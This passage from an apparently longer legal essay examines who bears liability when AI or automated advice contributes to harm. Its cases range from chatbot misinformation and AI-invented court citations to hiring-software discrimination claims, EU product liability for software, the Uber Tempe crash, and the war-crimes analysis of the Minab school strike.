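The ruling does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how it had tried to keep the chatbot accurate. An organisation that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a stronger defence. The facts were also unusually simple, since the machine's advice went straight to the person it harmed. A loan applicant who never sees the bank's score cannot claim to have relied on it and would have to base a claim on some other duty, perhaps one in a contract or a discrimination law. The surviving claims over nH Predict, for example, rest on the insurer's written promise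 about who would make its decisions.

### The professional who signs

Lawyers who file invented citations have an especially weak excuse. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together, as *Ayinde*. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a homeless man's claim against a London council. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either deliberately made up the citations or used AI and been untruthful about it. In the other case, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had used AI to help with the research, and his solicitor had filed the citations without checking them.

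The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the trainee's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had done so. Whoever signs a document is still responsible for checking it, but the heads of the firm or chambers can now be questioned if that person fails to.

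American courts have taken a similar view. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief containing fabricated quotations. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been candid about what happened.

This strictness seems fair because the check is quick and reliable. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all takes an hour. The lawyer can use a source independent of the machine and delete anything that fails the check, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has no database of correct answers to consult. Courts generally judge doctors by what a competent colleague would have done, so a doctor who follows wrong advice is negligent only if such a colleague would have rejected it. As these tools become common, courts may also find some doctors negligent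 for ignoring correct advice.

### The supplier that screens applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on whether a company that supplies advice can be liable for the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, rather than the employers.

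Workday replied that it supplies tools and its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the main claims continue. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software performed this function, and so took part in the decision, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin distinguished the software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might also use to filter applicants, because those apply only the criteria the employer gives them.

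The reasoning resembles the SCHUFA ruling, because both courts considered what customers had handed over to the supplier rather than how the supplier described itself. But Judge Lin was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the evidence shows that employers set every criterion and the software merely applied them, Workday's position becomes much stronger. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, which leaves disparate impact. That theory concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. It suits claims about software because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a person behind the score was prejudiced.

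In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over could join if they had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and Workday had denied them a recommendation. Workday said employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. It can still ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday denies that its software discriminated against anyone, and neither ruling decided whether it did.

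Employers remain liable for their own discrimination even if a supplier is liable too. Holding both liable seems right, because the supplier can test the software across many customers, which a small employer could not do, and the employer can choose not to use it.

### The manufacturer and the person in between

A manufacturer whose product gave bad advice may argue that a person's choice to act on it broke the chain of causation. Courts accept this argument when the later act is extraordinary or quite independent of the original fault. They are much less likely to accept it when the later act is what made the product dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, an act doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent. A company that sells diagnostic software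 can expect some doctors to follow the software's mistakes, so a doctor who does should rarely break the chain.

Under the "learned intermediary" rule in American law, makers of drugs and many medical devices generally satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor. But that warning does not automatically excuse a defective design, and it helps the patient only if the doctor has the time and information to act on it.

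The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) strengthens the position of people injured by software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

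The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates they control or from their failure to supply a security update. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The Horizon defendants needed rules like these, but they faced criminal trials and the directive covers only civil claims.

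Under a rule dating from 1985, the manufacturer's liability to the victim also does not shrink when somebody else contributed to the harm. Suppose defective software recommends a dangerous dose, a hospital doctor prescribes it without checking, and the patient suffers harm worth 100,000 euros. Even if a court thinks the hospital was 70 percent to blame, the patient can recover the full 100,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then try to recover 70,000 from the hospital under national law, but if the hospital cannot pay, the manufacturer bears that loss.

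The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover being refused a loan or a job interview, and discrimination alone gives no claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Refused applicants depend on contract, data protection and discrimination law, and on ordinary national rules on negligence.

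Wrong information also complicates liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours. It should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes information as such. Diagnostic software, however, exists to produce recommendations, so a systematic error in them looks much more like a defect. But if a hospital entered the wrong weight for a patient into a sound program, the patient would have to argue that the program should have caught the mistake. Courts have yet to decide how far manufacturers must guard against their customers' bad data.

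### The person with the least power

Under vicarious liability and product liability, a company or public body tends to pay the damages. The human operator is more exposed to discipline and criminal charges. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising the car and could take control. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

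Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Uber could have made such crashes less likely for every driver it employed, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

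Contracts can also shift liability to the people who use a system, as they did for the subpostmasters who had to answer for the shortfalls Horizon showed. A software supplier might require customers to check every output of its tool. That is reasonable if customers can do the checking, but if the tool is useful only because it handles more cases than anyone could review, the clause makes customers bear the losses without helping to prevent them.

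### Verifying a target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, does not make every civilian death unlawful. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) applies its main rules to the missile strike on the school in Minab. He doubts that the Americans broke the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, assuming they honestly believed the building belonged to the naval base. The proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, is also of little use here, because attackers who are unaware of any civilians have no civilian harm to weigh. He concludes that the strike almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions.

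That duty requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though it accepts the general rule as customary law. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that since 2023 the Pentagon's manual has required forces to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual is more lenient about what counts as a breach. It requires good faith based on the information available at the time, and does not treat poor military judgement as a violation in itself.

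Much depends on whether "available" includes the analyst's 2019 remark and the public images of the playground. If only the contents of the target file count, a military could make its duty easier to meet by keeping worse files. The word "feasible" should prevent this, since it covers what the attackers could have found out.

What is feasible also depends on rank. An officer who has a minute to review each target cannot correct a database, but a senior commander can order new imagery or postpone a strike. Kumar quotes commentators who conclude that the duty to obtain information in advance can extend to the highest levels of command. The United States chose the day this war began and how many sites to hit in the first hours. Lack of time may therefore be a good excuse for the last person who reviewed the file, but it is a poor one for the institution.

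Using Maven changes none of these duties, because a recommendation is one piece of the information a commander must assess. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody should make targeting decisions based solely on automated recommendations. That rule is sensible, but a human reviewer who consulted the same outdated record would have satisfied it without saving the school.

### The mental element

A breach of the law of war isn't always a war crime, because a war crime requires a person with a guilty state of mind. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), explains that the drafters deliberately left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague. But that failure can be evidence of another crime, such as launching an indiscriminate attack.

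Lawyers disagree about whether that crime requires intent or recklessness is enough. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Kumar cites decisions of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that accepted recklessness. American military practice generally requires intent. In 2015, a US aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but declined to call the attack a war crime, because the term was typically reserved for intentional acts.

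The table applies both views to what the person who approved a strike on a school might have known.

| What the person knew | Breach of the duty to verify | War crime if recklessness is enough | War crime if intent is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a school | The more serious rule against attacking civilians applies | Yes | Yes |
| There was a substantial risk that it was civilian, and a further check was possible | Yes | Probably | No |
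| Nothing suspicious, but a feasible check would have revealed the school | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing suspicious, after every feasible check | No | No | No |

The third row gives commanders an uncomfortable incentive to look less closely, because a prosecutor can then prove less about what they knew. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* similarly distinguishes between cases by what the attackers knew. It treats a failure to recognise the school as gross negligence and a serious violation, and calls for a war crimes investigation only into the possibility that the attackers knew about the school and went ahead without proper precautions.

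Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats gross failures to verify as evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that those who chose the targets could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. The public evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Anyone who compared the images would have noticed the school, but this doesn't prove that the person who approved the strike had seen the images.

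### The UN findings on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on the strike. It had interviewed 73 people about events in Iran and examined satellite images, photographs and videos, but the United States had not answered its requests for information. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. It considered that the failure to update the database and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

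The mission pointed out that the murals, school signs and play areas had been publicly visible before the strike. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that the mission also cited public statements by the president and the defence secretary as indications that they had given civilian protection and international law a lower priority. A Reuters correction in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) replaces a mention of an Iranian commander with the site's proximity to the naval complex. The correction matters legally because a commander would have been a lawful target, and the attackers would have had to weigh the harm to the children against the value of killing him.

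"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the mission cannot bring charges. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, and said Iran was the only party that had committed war crimes.

Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) also rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes, although its author calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

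The mission's finding that the United States was aware of the risk seems to be its weakest. A state's knowledge is spread among many people. An analyst may have known that the building looked like a school, and a commander may have known that many records were old, without either knowing what the other knew. A court trying one of them could not simply treat that person as having known both facts.

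The warnings about outdated records that commanders reportedly overrode would be better evidence of awareness than the murals, but they may not show awareness of a substantial risk to the school in particular. Suppose one in 200 targets on a list of 1,000 is really civilian. Each target has only a 0.5 percent chance of being a mistake, which may not sound substantial. But the list should contain about five mistakes, and if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. A commander who approves the list could be nearly certain that the attacks will kill civilians by mistake while having no particular reason to doubt the school. Criminal law usually examines one attack at a time, which favours the commander. The duty to take precautions fits better, because it can require a commander to fix the process that produced the list.

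*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), published on 17 November by the law professors Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum, examined whether the available evidence showed a violation of humanitarian law. The second part of their analysis, Just Security's *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later and considered American accountability. Separating these questions is useful because the United States may have broken the law even if no prosecutor could convict anyone.

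Two days before the UN report came out, Trumbull (2026) argued in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. This seems to be because a ruined school and a list of the dead are compatible with all four rows of the table above, and the evidence that would distinguish the rows is in classified files and people's memories. That is a good reason to be cautious in the first week, but a weaker one nine months later, when the Pentagon still has not published its own report.

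### Who could answer for the strike

Rona says the ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. American prosecutors could use the War Crimes Act, which incorporates an old treaty rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. Rona argues that this makes failure to take precautions a crime under American law. His reading is possible but ambitious, since the rule lists buildings devoted to religion, art, science and charity but not schools, and he does not settle what state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove. He sees no prospect of a case under the present administration, but no time limit would prevent a later one from bringing it.

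Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike are more exposed to liability than those who carried it out. A commander can be liable for violations they knew or should have known their policies would cause. A subordinate who launched the missile would be liable only if they knew the order was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful, which an order to hit a supposed naval building was not. In law, people further removed from the act are therefore easier to hold liable in war than they were in Tempe. But Kumar finds that the Pentagon has disciplined personnel in only a few comparable cases and that its inquiries have tended not to consider war crimes.

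A state's responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone. If American forces broke the duty to verify, the United States owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, but collecting it can be difficult. The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the government and the companies that had built Aegis, and a federal appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that the law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people whom the military attacked, even by mistake.

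Iran took that case to the International Court of Justice, and the United States settled in 1996. Without admitting liability, it agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranians on board $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the other victims. Iran had based its claim partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty, so the families in Minab cannot rely on it.
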